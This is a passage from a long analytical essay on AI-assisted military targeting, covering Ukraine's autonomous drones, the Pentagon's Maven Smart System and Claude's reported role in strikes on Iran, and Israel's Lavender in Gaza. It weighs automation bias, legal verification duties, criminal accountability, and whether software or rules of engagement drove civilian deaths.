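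Some drones now do more than follow a target that an operator has locked onto. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the March 2025 report that gave the hit rates, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and said that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. By May 2026 that description looked dated. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who told the BBC that Ukraine launches Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where the drones find and track Russian military targets themselves. The defence ministry's August 2026 page lists two common uses for its models. In one, an operator acquires a target and the drone finishes the approach. In the other, the drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts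 "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say whether a person must always approve the attack.

Experts interviewed in September 2026 for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still expected drones to keep human operators. One gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, develops an error on the way and threatens friendly troops or civilians.

### One strike from the screen to the target

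A strike that Méheut and Konovalova watched from an underground command post shows how these tools are used together. They do not report how it ended or whether the drones had terminal guidance, so steps 5 and 6 illustrate how it could have gone.

1. Drone video plays on screens in the command post. Software draws coloured frames around what it recognises: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, orange where it cannot tell them apart. A frame flashes red around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line.
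2. A duty officer sees the frame and logs the soldier's coordinates.
3. Delta puts a marker on the map, which every unit nearby can see. Within minutes three attack drones are in the air.
4. The first drone misses. The officer sends the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.
5. A pilot in one of those teams finds the soldier on his own screen and locks onto him. At 400 metres a jammer cuts the link, and the drone flies on alone.
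6. The drone hits the soldier or misses him, and the result goes into Delta for whoever looks at that tree line next.

Decision support covers steps 1 to 4, and the drone attacks autonomously only in step 5. Before that attack, the officer and then the pilot look at the target on recent video. In a chain that ended with a Hornet, an operator would send the drone towards a stretch of road, and software would find the lorry and steer the drone into it. The officer's marker would still be on the map, but it might show an area where Russian lorries drive rather than a particular lorry. The same army can therefore use the same map for either kind of attack.

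### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Ukraine's Delta system joined every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that the American equivalent did not. But the Pentagon has worked on targeting software since April 2017, when it set up Project Maven because American drones over the Middle East were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The footage exceeded 4 million hours by 2019, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Thousands of people labelled images so that engineers could train software to recognise objects in it. By the end of 2017 Maven was supporting intelligence units in the war against Islamic State. Google helped to build it but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Palantir then became the main contractor.

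Image recognition is now one part of the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes in detail. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version that US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark places that troops may not strike.

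In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user validates and selects a target that the software has detected. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

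CSIS concludes that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison gives little indication of how many targets were correct, and mistakes in an exercise put no civilians at risk.

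In February 2024, US forces used Maven in more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, its first large use in combat that officials described. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped find the targets and that people had checked its suggestions and made the decisions.

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, came next. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto classified networks. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, draft courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of objects detected by the image software. An unnamed official told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain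 from image recognition.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Vision of Humanity reports that, according to US Central Command, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 90 seconds. According to a White House count of 8 April, they had struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials have confirmed that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

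The official account does not include how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before the system existed, but the opening day is a poor test of the software because staff can prepare targets for weeks before a planned air campaign. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The average over the 38 days was about 340, below the about 430 a day that Israel struck in the first five weeks in Gaza.

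Claude's part in the strikes is known from press reports. According to The Decoder's summary of them, the Washington Post found that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets* reports that Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to Maven, although the Pentagon had already banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

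The Post attributes the suggestions to the system as a whole, so the common summary of these reports, "Claude chose the targets", goes further than they do. Maven's image-recognition models were already finding objects before Claude was added, and Claude could have summarised, ranked or explained what they found without detecting anything itself. No public source separates Claude's contribution from the rest of the system's.

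The worst reported strike on civilians hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day. Arms Control Association reports more than 170 dead, mostly pupils. *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making* (Qalyoen, 2026), a student thesis that relays press reports, gives more than 150. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had determined that the United States was responsible. The Defense Department told CNN that it was investigating and that it would be inappropriate to comment.

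It is much less certain whether software played any part in the strike. According to media reports, the school's building was formerly part of a military complex. Qalyoen relays an allegation that the system relied on old satellite images and that limited human review let the mistake through. This would fit the building's reported history, but nobody has published evidence that Maven proposed the school as a target. An old entry on a target list compiled by people would have led to the same strike. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency, an error the United States blamed partly on outdated maps. If Maven did propose the school, investigators would also need to find out why the building had no blue box around it.

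### How these cases differ from Gaza

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators soon compared Iran with Gaza. Mother Jones covers Israel's AI-detected targets, Ukrainian and Russian drones that steer themselves over the last 500 metres, and the use of Claude in the Iran war in a single paragraph on AI in warfare. These cases differ greatly on the three points that matter most for civilians.

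| | Ukraine | US strikes on Iran | Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software proposes | Mostly equipment, and soldiers seen on video | Mostly military sites and equipment, as officials describe them | Buildings, including homes (Gospel), and individual people (Lavender) |
| Where the strikes fall | The front line, and supply roads behind it | Sites across a large country | Often family homes, at night |
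| Civilians nearby | Few at the front, more along the roads | From almost none to a full school | 2.3 million people in about 365 square kilometres |

An officer can check whether software has correctly marked a tank by looking at the image, but no image shows whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing. An officer who doubts a Lavender score has to go back to the phone records or find another source. Ukraine also targets people, who made up a quarter of its verified targets in October 2025. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026), a weaker source, credits Ukrainian drones with more than 200,000 targets that June and nearly 30,000 soldiers killed or wounded. But Ukrainian operators attack a soldier because of where he is and what they see him doing on screen, whereas Lavender's list consisted of names.

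Location affects how often targeting errors happen and how much harm they do. Ukraine's drones have created a zone several miles wide in which they can hit anything that moves. A crude program that treated every moving person there as a soldier would nearly always be right, because most civilians have presumably left. The same program would be wrong about almost everyone in Gaza City. Ukraine's advantage shrinks as its drones fly further behind the front, since civilian lorries presumably use the roads to Crimea too. In Iran, which is more than 4,000 times the size of Gaza, an error can be harmless at an isolated missile site and catastrophic in a town such as Minab, where the pupils were all in one building.

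There is still a case for one label, because all these armies use software to shorten the time between noticing something and attacking it, and a person approves most of the strikes. Software also moves easily between uses, so lawmakers who waited to see how an army used a product would act too late. Palantir sells to both Ukraine and the Pentagon, and the United States has used software to score people as well as to look for vehicles. The National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly analysed phone metadata from Pakistan and gave high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist groups, although Nadibaidze and colleagues think the scores were probably only one part of choosing targets.

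"AI decision-support system" is therefore a reasonable label for duties that should apply everywhere, such as testing software before use and recording what it proposed, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is to civilians. Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate cannot be applied to Maven, and Delta's record against Russian artillery does not show that similar tools are safe in a city. The rules would also have to differ. A ban on scoring people from their phone data would stop Lavender but leave almost all of Delta unaffected. It would not have protected the school in Minab, where the alleged fault was an old image of a building.

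## What a human approval adds to a machine's recommendation

In every army's account of these systems, a person can refuse what the software nominates. How much this protects civilians depends on how often the person refuses when the software is wrong. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls the share of mistakes that the person catches the "detection rate". An officer who approves everything has a detection rate of zero. Rejecting one nomination in ten at random does little better, because it removes a tenth of the real targets along with a tenth of the mistakes and leaves the list as inaccurate as before. Review makes the list more accurate only if the officer rejects wrong nominations more often than right ones.

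### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software recommends a man as a target because his phone is often near the phones of known fighters. To judge the recommendation, an officer needs evidence, time, the freedom to reject it, and some idea of how often the software is wrong.

Wolf describes two ways of using evidence. One is a "human plausibility test", in which the officer looks over the data that the software used and asks whether the nomination looks right. This test is weak when the software has combined hundreds of features, and it fails when the data are wrong but look ordinary, as when a location record tracks the nominated man's phone while his brother is carrying it.

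A human reviewer can also add evidence the software did not use. The reported check on Lavender's junior targets, whether the person was a man, counts as new evidence. But new evidence helps only if it separates fighters from civilians. Lavender reportedly learned from armed groups with no women in their military wings, so most of the civilians it wrongly flagged were probably men too, and the check would not have caught them. A report from someone who knows the person flagged would be far more useful, but would take much longer to get.

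The time an officer needs to review a recommendation depends on what they have to check. An operator can see in seconds whether the software has put a frame around a tank or a tractor. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published a harder scenario in 2026. A commander receives a recommendation from an ally's software with a confidence score of 0.94. Staff the commander has never met spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Ninety seconds is long enough to ask whether the staff followed the procedure, but not to examine sixteen hours of their work. The article attributes the strike's good outcome to luck.

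The approver is formally always free to refuse, but the officer may have to explain a refusal, the target may escape, and a superior may be counting targets, as +972 Magazine's sources described. A wrong approval may have no consequences for the officer, since armies often do not find out who was in a house they bombed. However, in research on blame, people generally condemn harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which should make officers cautious. Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, writes instead on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog that military personnel working with a machine under time pressure tend to prefer action. Both could be true, because the cautious choice for an officer is whichever one the unit does not require them to justify.

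An officer who knows that one nomination in ten is wrong can judge how carefully to check each one, even without knowing which are wrong. A score of 0.94 may only measure how closely the target resembles the examples the software learned from, not a 6 per cent chance of error, and nobody may have compared such scores with what troops later found. Viveros Álvarez adds that a developer's stated error rate can mislead when a system keeps learning from changing data.

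A low error rate makes people check recommendations less carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, medical informatics researchers, found that people made more errors of over-reliance when their software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 of every 100 nominations and reviewers catch half of those mistakes, so 5 get through. If a better program is wrong in only 5 but reviewers catch just one mistake in ten, an average of 4.5 get through, almost as many as before.

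### Experiments on automation bias

Over-reliance on software leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss something because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on its wrong advice. The experiments most relevant to targeting have measured errors of commission.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who do this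 kind of work, but they did not test any soldiers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 finished it, for a tiny bonus on their course marks. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

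Each participant learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change it. The researchers randomised whether the adviser was an AI or a person, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. The researchers looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

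Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 easy rounds (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for the public. These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated chance of being misled was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been well tested as when it was still in training, a distinction the public did not make.

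The paper presents this as early evidence that military education can teach people to trust software about as much as it deserves, but says it cannot prove that training was the cause. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores accounts for some of this difference, but the groups also took the test three years apart, and the public came from nine countries.

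The experiment counts only cadets who dropped a right answer for a wrong one, so it does not show that cadets catch 92 per cent of the AI's mistakes. It leaves out cases where a cadet started with a wrong answer and the adviser agreed. Cadets also committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target nomination usually sees the software's answer first and has no opinion of his own to defend. He may also lack the evidence to check it, and he may do the job hundreds of times rather than the cadets' ten.

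*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), an earlier review by other researchers, suggests that motive matters as much as training. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by working faster and had no stake in the answers. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Intelligence officers are also experts doing their own jobs, so they may be less prone to bias, but a quota for targets would give them the same reason to hurry as the online workers. The review also notes that bias grows when the task is a difficult prediction. Deciding from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like such a prediction than like recognising a tail fin.

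Explanations do not necessarily help people judge a machine's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that designs work best when they make users verify the output, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. This matters now that the Pentagon has added a language model to Maven. A language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of a nomination, and an officer might find that harder to reject than a label, which was all the adviser in the aircraft test gave.

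People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting software that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. In 2003, by contrast, errors in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, in units that habitually left the automated settings on. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44 per cent of easy rounds, and the public in 45 per cent. Those figures look too high, because the number of rounds suggests that they include cases in which the adviser only confirmed the participant's first answer.

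### Checking 37,000 names

By the reported figures for Lavender, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Careful review at 30 minutes each would have taken 18,500 hours. If the list contains 3,700 mistakes and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of them, they approve the remaining 3,700 × (1 − *d*).

| Time per name | Hours of work | Detection rate *d* (illustrative) | Wrong names approved |
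|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.2 | 2,960 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 0.5 | 1,850 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 0.8 | 740 |

The values of *d* and their link to review time are invented. No public source gives a detection rate for Lavender's reviewers. If they check only whether the person is a man, *d* could be close to zero, and an extra minute on that check would not raise it. Even a much longer review can miss an error. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul followed a car for hours before a drone strike that killed ten civilians and no militants.

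The 300 soldiers who reportedly staffed the Israeli army's "target factory" early in the war could have checked all 37,000 names in about 41 minutes at 20 seconds each, or in about eight working days at half an hour each. They had other work, and many may not have been trained for this, but the army could have found time for the longer checks over a war that lasted many months.

The bottom row of the table requires 18,294 more hours of work than the top row and removes 2,220 more wrong names, which is a little over eight hours per additional wrong name removed. Careful reviewers would also reject some real members of Hamas. If they rejected 5 per cent of the 33,300 correct names, 1,665 members would come off the list.

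Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post's investigation, say early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But the same investigation reported periods when the only check was of the target's sex. If commanders set that level of confidence, they were choosing how many mistakes to send to the reviewers. The figures in the table are for names, not deaths.

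### What the law asks of the person who approves

Wolf argues that when software does much of the work, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every step where mistakes can enter. These steps include commanders deciding which group of people the army may attack, engineers choosing the features that identify its members, the software applying them, an officer confirming the result, and another tool locating the person. Care at one step is worthless if the army is careless at the next. For example, an army that studies a factory thoroughly and concludes that it is a lawful target wastes that study if it orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell the factory from neighbouring buildings. So an officer's approval does not excuse a badly chosen threshold.

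Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, not merely possible, given both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf weighs the civilians a precaution would spare against the burden it would place on the army. Suppose an extra check halves the number of wrong nominations. If the software is wrong 20 times in 100, the check prevents 20 mistakes per 200 nominations. If it is wrong once in 100, the check prevents one. The same check may be compulsory for the first program but optional for the second, so an army has to measure its software's error rate before it can know what the law requires. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, Wolf writes, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids outright.

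On the illustrative figures above, eight hours of work per wrong name is hard to call infeasible for an army with hundreds of targeting staff. The army could reply that some targets would escape while it checked. That argument is strong when a rocket crew is about to fire, but weak when the target is a junior member who sleeps at the same address every night.

According to Wolf, Israel responds that officers verify targets just as they would without AI. If they do, the software only determines whom they look at first, and there is little legal basis for objection. The dispute is therefore about what the officers did.

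Lawyers generally judge an approver by what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. The Cove holds that this test still applies when the recommendation comes from AI, but that published Australian doctrine does not explain how. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum review time or a required rate of detecting errors.

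Commanders can reasonably rely on software, as they do on analysts they have never met, when it has a record of good performance in similar conditions and the officer asks about anything that looks odd. The Cove suggests five questions for the legal officer to ask before a strike, including whether the commander could identify the target as lawful on the available verification, "independent of the AI". An officer who has only a score and a recording of a man's voice would have to answer no.

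Some military researchers think human judgement should be sought before the final approval rather than at it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that insisting on close control of machines gives up military advantage. They would have commanders set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, as they do for subordinates they trust to act on their own. In target nomination, commanders would then decide the threshold and training data. That fits Wolf's point about earlier steps, but replacing the final check with it would be dangerous. Commanders trust subordinates because they have trained with them and can ask them to explain their decisions, but an officer cannot question a score in that way.

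### Who is criminally responsible for a mistaken strike

A careless strike can break the law of armed conflict without being a crime, because international criminal law usually requires intent and knowledge, not just negligence. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) consider an officer who approves a strike on a civilian whom the software has wrongly identified as a combatant. The officer meant to hit that person but believed him to be a combatant, so the case depends on whether his mistake of fact was reasonable. The defence can easily argue that it was, because the army gave him the software and told him it was accurate. If engineers have changed the system since the strike, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it selected the civilian.

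The difficulty does not arise in every strike that involves AI. Scharf and Bazzy describe Israel's attack on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, in late 2023. An experimental audio tool estimated his location from his calls, and the army approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Here the software found the right man, and officers decided whether killing him justified the expected harm. A court could examine that decision under the ordinary proportionality rule.

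For mistaken strikes, Scharf and Bazzy propose adapting two existing doctrines. Under command responsibility, superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate" that the commander must test, supervise and be able to stop, and they would extend the duty to developers and procurement officers. But command responsibility requires a crime by someone else. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who approves a strike by honest mistake has not committed one either, so a court would have to create a new underlying crime before it could hold the commander responsible for failing to prevent it.

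The other doctrine is accessory liability. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, as an accessory for knowingly helping a group of fighters commit crimes, including killings, in the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly supply or use a dangerously unreliable targeting system could be accessories in the same way, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". Katanga's group had a criminal purpose, so the comparison works for someone who knowingly helps a unit attack civilians but is strained for an engineer or officer in a unit that tries to hit combatants and often fails.

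Knowledge may be easier to prove against a senior commander than against the officer who approves a single target. That officer knows only that the man might be a civilian, but a general who authorises strikes on 37,000 people after being told that one in ten is wrongly identified can be practically certain that some strikes will hit civilians, even if he cannot say which. The court's statute defines knowledge to include awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a prosecutor could argue that this covers the general. The defence would reply that every commander of a large air campaign knows some bombs will hit the wrong people, and the law does not make all of them war criminals. To win, the prosecutor would probably need to show that the general also turned down feasible checks. No court has tested the argument on a system like Lavender.

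Other lawyers want strict liability, which would not require proof of intent or even carelessness. Scharf and Bazzy reject it because international criminal law treats moral fault as essential for grave crimes, and because the court's statute would need amending. They also fear that negotiating new rules could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

### The case for decision support

The humanitarian argument for these systems is that people do this work badly without them. Human analysts put the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on a target list, and a ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner. Officers in wartime are tired, frightened and short of information. A program applies the same threshold to the five-hundredth nomination as to the first. It can combine drone video, intercepts and satellite images that no single analyst has time to review, and it may find a report that clears a suspect. It can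 also check every proposed target against a list of hospitals, schools and aid depots, while staff working by hand may check only the doubtful ones.

Software can also protect civilians more directly. Armies can use it to estimate how many people are still in a neighbourhood, to warn that an image is out of date, or to check a building again just before a strike. The Cove cites Australian research on "minimally-just autonomy", in which weapons would learn at least to recognise protected objects and people showing signs of surrender, and avoid attacking them. Faster searching should also leave more time for verification. A system can also record what it recommended and who approved it, information that investigators lack for many older strikes. Wolf, though not enthusiastic about AI support, sees no intrinsic reason why it must produce more wrong targets than the methods it replaces.

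Viveros Álvarez doubts most of this. Her main objection is brittleness, meaning that software can fail badly in situations its training data did not cover. If fighters once use a school bus unlawfully, a system might treat every school bus as a target. Software can repeat that mistake wherever the pattern occurs, whereas a tired officer can make one bad decision. She also argues that AI will never be perfect, but neither will people, so this is a weak objection. Her point about quantity is stronger. Even a low error rate can put thousands of civilians at risk if the software produces targets fast enough. An army that attacks 100 targets a day and gets 10 per cent wrong makes 10 mistakes. Better software might cut the error rate to 5 per cent but raise the number of attacks to 400 a day, and the army would then make 20 mistakes.

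The humanitarian case for the software depends on how the army uses it. The error rate has to be lower than the old method's, and the army has to measure it in the war it is fighting. Reviewers need evidence that the software did not use. Staff must spend at least part of the time they save on checking, and officers must be able to refuse a recommendation without being punished.

Ukraine's use of Avengers on the front line comes closest to meeting these conditions, although the figure for false alarms is missing. The operator sees the same video as the software and can recognise a tank unaided, and few civilians are nearby if both make a mistake.

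The reports from Gaza describe nearly the opposite for junior targets. The sample check gave the army an error rate, but officers then changed the threshold. The new evidence was a man's voice. +972 Magazine's sources say the time saved went into more strikes. If the army's account is accurate, analysts independently examine every target, which would meet the condition on evidence. Neither account includes a comparison with the error rate of the pre-war method.

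The Pentagon's evidence on Maven concerns speed and staff numbers. The West Point experiment offers some support for the idea that trained officers will resist bad advice, at least when they can see the answer for themselves, but it cannot show how often Maven's users do. The Cove proposes a record after each strike that names the model, its confidence score and what staff did to verify the target. With enough of these records, and honest follow-up on who was hit, an army could calculate its reviewers' detection rate instead of assuming one.

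## Whether the software or the orders account for the scale of killing

If the reports from Gaza are right, commanders chose Lavender's threshold, decided how much checking each name needed, and used the time they saved to carry out more strikes. Several writers conclude that the software explains little about how many people died. They argue that the phrase "automation of killing" attributes commanders' decisions to a machine.

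### The case against blaming the machine

+972 Magazine wrote that AI "did most of the work" of identifying junior militants. Zhanpei Fang, a doctoral student who works on machine learning, replies in *Ghost in a rhetorical machine*, an essay from about seven months into the war, that "exactly zero human agency has been removed". She argues that people made the important choices before the software scored anyone, when they decided which data to collect, which to leave out and how to label the examples. Even an error rate of 0.005 per cent would not change her view, because she thinks the debate about precision disguises what the army intended.

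Fang cites others who make similar arguments. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects that people treat the data as plain signs of who is a militant, though engineers produced the data through a long series of classifications. Kelly Weirich describes Lavender as a "blank space" in the chain of responsibility that also gives the killing an air of authority.

Fang doesn't think the method is new either. In the late 1960s the US Air Force scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, and IBM computers used their signals to predict where convoys would be. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by Kevin Baker, recounts that the sensors could not distinguish a lorry from an ox cart. The CIA reported that the air force claimed to have hit more lorries in a single year than were believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

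Baker applies the objection to the school in Minab. He writes that a Defense Intelligence Agency database, not updated since at least 2013, still classed the building as a military facility, although the school appeared on Google Maps. Journalists and members of Congress asked whether Claude had picked the target, which Baker thinks gave cover to the people who had decided to speed up targeting and start the war. A Philadelphia Inquirer column (2026) likewise called the AI debate important but "something of a red herring". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list. Baker adds that Maven processed that list but offers no evidence of how the school's entry moved through the system.

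These writers are right that people are responsible, but that doesn't settle whether fewer people would have died without the software. A driver who crashes at 200 kilometres an hour is fully to blame, even though he could not have crashed at that speed in a car with a top speed of 60. Fang herself writes that the systems have "massive psychological benefits for those pressing the buttons". B., the senior officer who spoke to +972 Magazine, said that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier". If the software made killing easier, it probably increased the number of deaths.

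Fang also goes beyond the evidence when she writes that the training data seem to have labelled every adult man as a possible militant. The reported training examples were known members, including some ministry employees and civil defence workers, and 37,000 names is a small fraction of Gaza's men.

The reporters never blamed software alone. +972 Magazine's first investigation attributed the killing to wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian deaths, and AI. Yuval Abraham, who wrote both investigations, told Democracy Now! that the systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, killed whole families. However, the Lavender article at one point attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions", the kind of wording Fang argues against.

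### What the orders allowed

The best evidence on the orders comes from a New York Times investigation of December 2024. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. According to Ynet's summary, the high command issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that gave mid-ranking officers wide authority to attack thousands of places in Gaza. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that they could risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. Earlier limits had been zero or five, and rarely ten. The army acknowledged to the Times that the rules had changed but maintained that they were lawful, according to the Australian site Country News.

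Some of +972 Magazine's sources had already described a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and said the army had previously allowed none for targets of that rank. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which fell to five and then rose again. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the army halved the limit for low-level targets from November. The limits for senior commanders were far higher. One source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission to risk 15 civilians.

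The new rules let officers attack militants at home, not only when they were alone outside. According to UN figures, 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month, belonged to 1,340 families. Three of +972's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive ones, and that such a bomb usually brought down the whole house. The army did not attack junior targets who lived in tower blocks, because hitting a single floor required a more expensive bomb.

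The army told +972 that it weighs the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually. A limit that applied to all junior targets is hard to reconcile with that claim.

One man's case comes close to a controlled comparison. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the army targeted him in 2014 after giving warnings, then targeted him again in 2023 without any and killed 20 of his relatives. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need software to identify him as a target, but the rules had changed. A single case can't show how often this happened.

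### Multiplying three numbers

Civilian deaths from strikes on nominated targets are the product of three numbers:

civilian deaths = targets nominated × share attacked × civilians killed per strike

Suppose an army nominates 1,000 targets, attacks half of them and kills one civilian per strike, so 500 civilians die. If new software raises nominations to 10,000 and everything else stays the same, 5,000 die. If the army still nominates 1,000 targets but commanders permit ten times as many civilian deaths per strike, and actual deaths rise in proportion, 5,000 also die. The death toll alone therefore doesn't show whether the software or the orders caused the increase.

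If the army changes both its software and its orders, 50,000 people die. Undoing either change would reduce the toll to 5,000, so each "accounts for" 90 per cent of the deaths, and the two shares add up to 180 per cent. In that case there is no correct way to divide the deaths between the software and the orders.

Rough figures suggest that both the number of targets struck and the deaths per target rose in Gaza between the 2014 war and 2023. Metagora (2023), a blog, gives between 5,266 and 6,231 targets for the 51 days of the 2014 war. Common Dreams puts the Palestinian dead in that war at more than 2,300. (It calls them all civilians, but the figure is close to the usual total with fighters included.) In 2023 Israel struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, and the UN had counted 11,078 dead by 11 November. Israel therefore struck 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets in less time, and deaths per target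 rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7.

These are crude averages. The death counts include fighters and people killed in ground fighting, and leave out bodies still under rubble. The software also doesn't account for all the extra targets, because some came from decisions about what to bomb. Half of the targets in the first five days were high-rises and other "power targets", and one source told +972 Magazine that he and his colleagues had to look for towers with half a floor that they could attribute to Hamas.

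In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of Maven, a pace not far below Israel's in Gaza. Vision of Humanity cites a count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths. Even if American strikes caused all of them, that is about 0.13 per target, less than a fifth of the Gaza figure. Gaza is much more crowded, so American rules don't explain the whole difference, but an army can evidently use targeting software to run a fast campaign without killing as many people per target as Israel did.

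### How software changes all three numbers

Besides lengthening the list of targets, software can affect how many of them an army attacks and how many people die in each strike.

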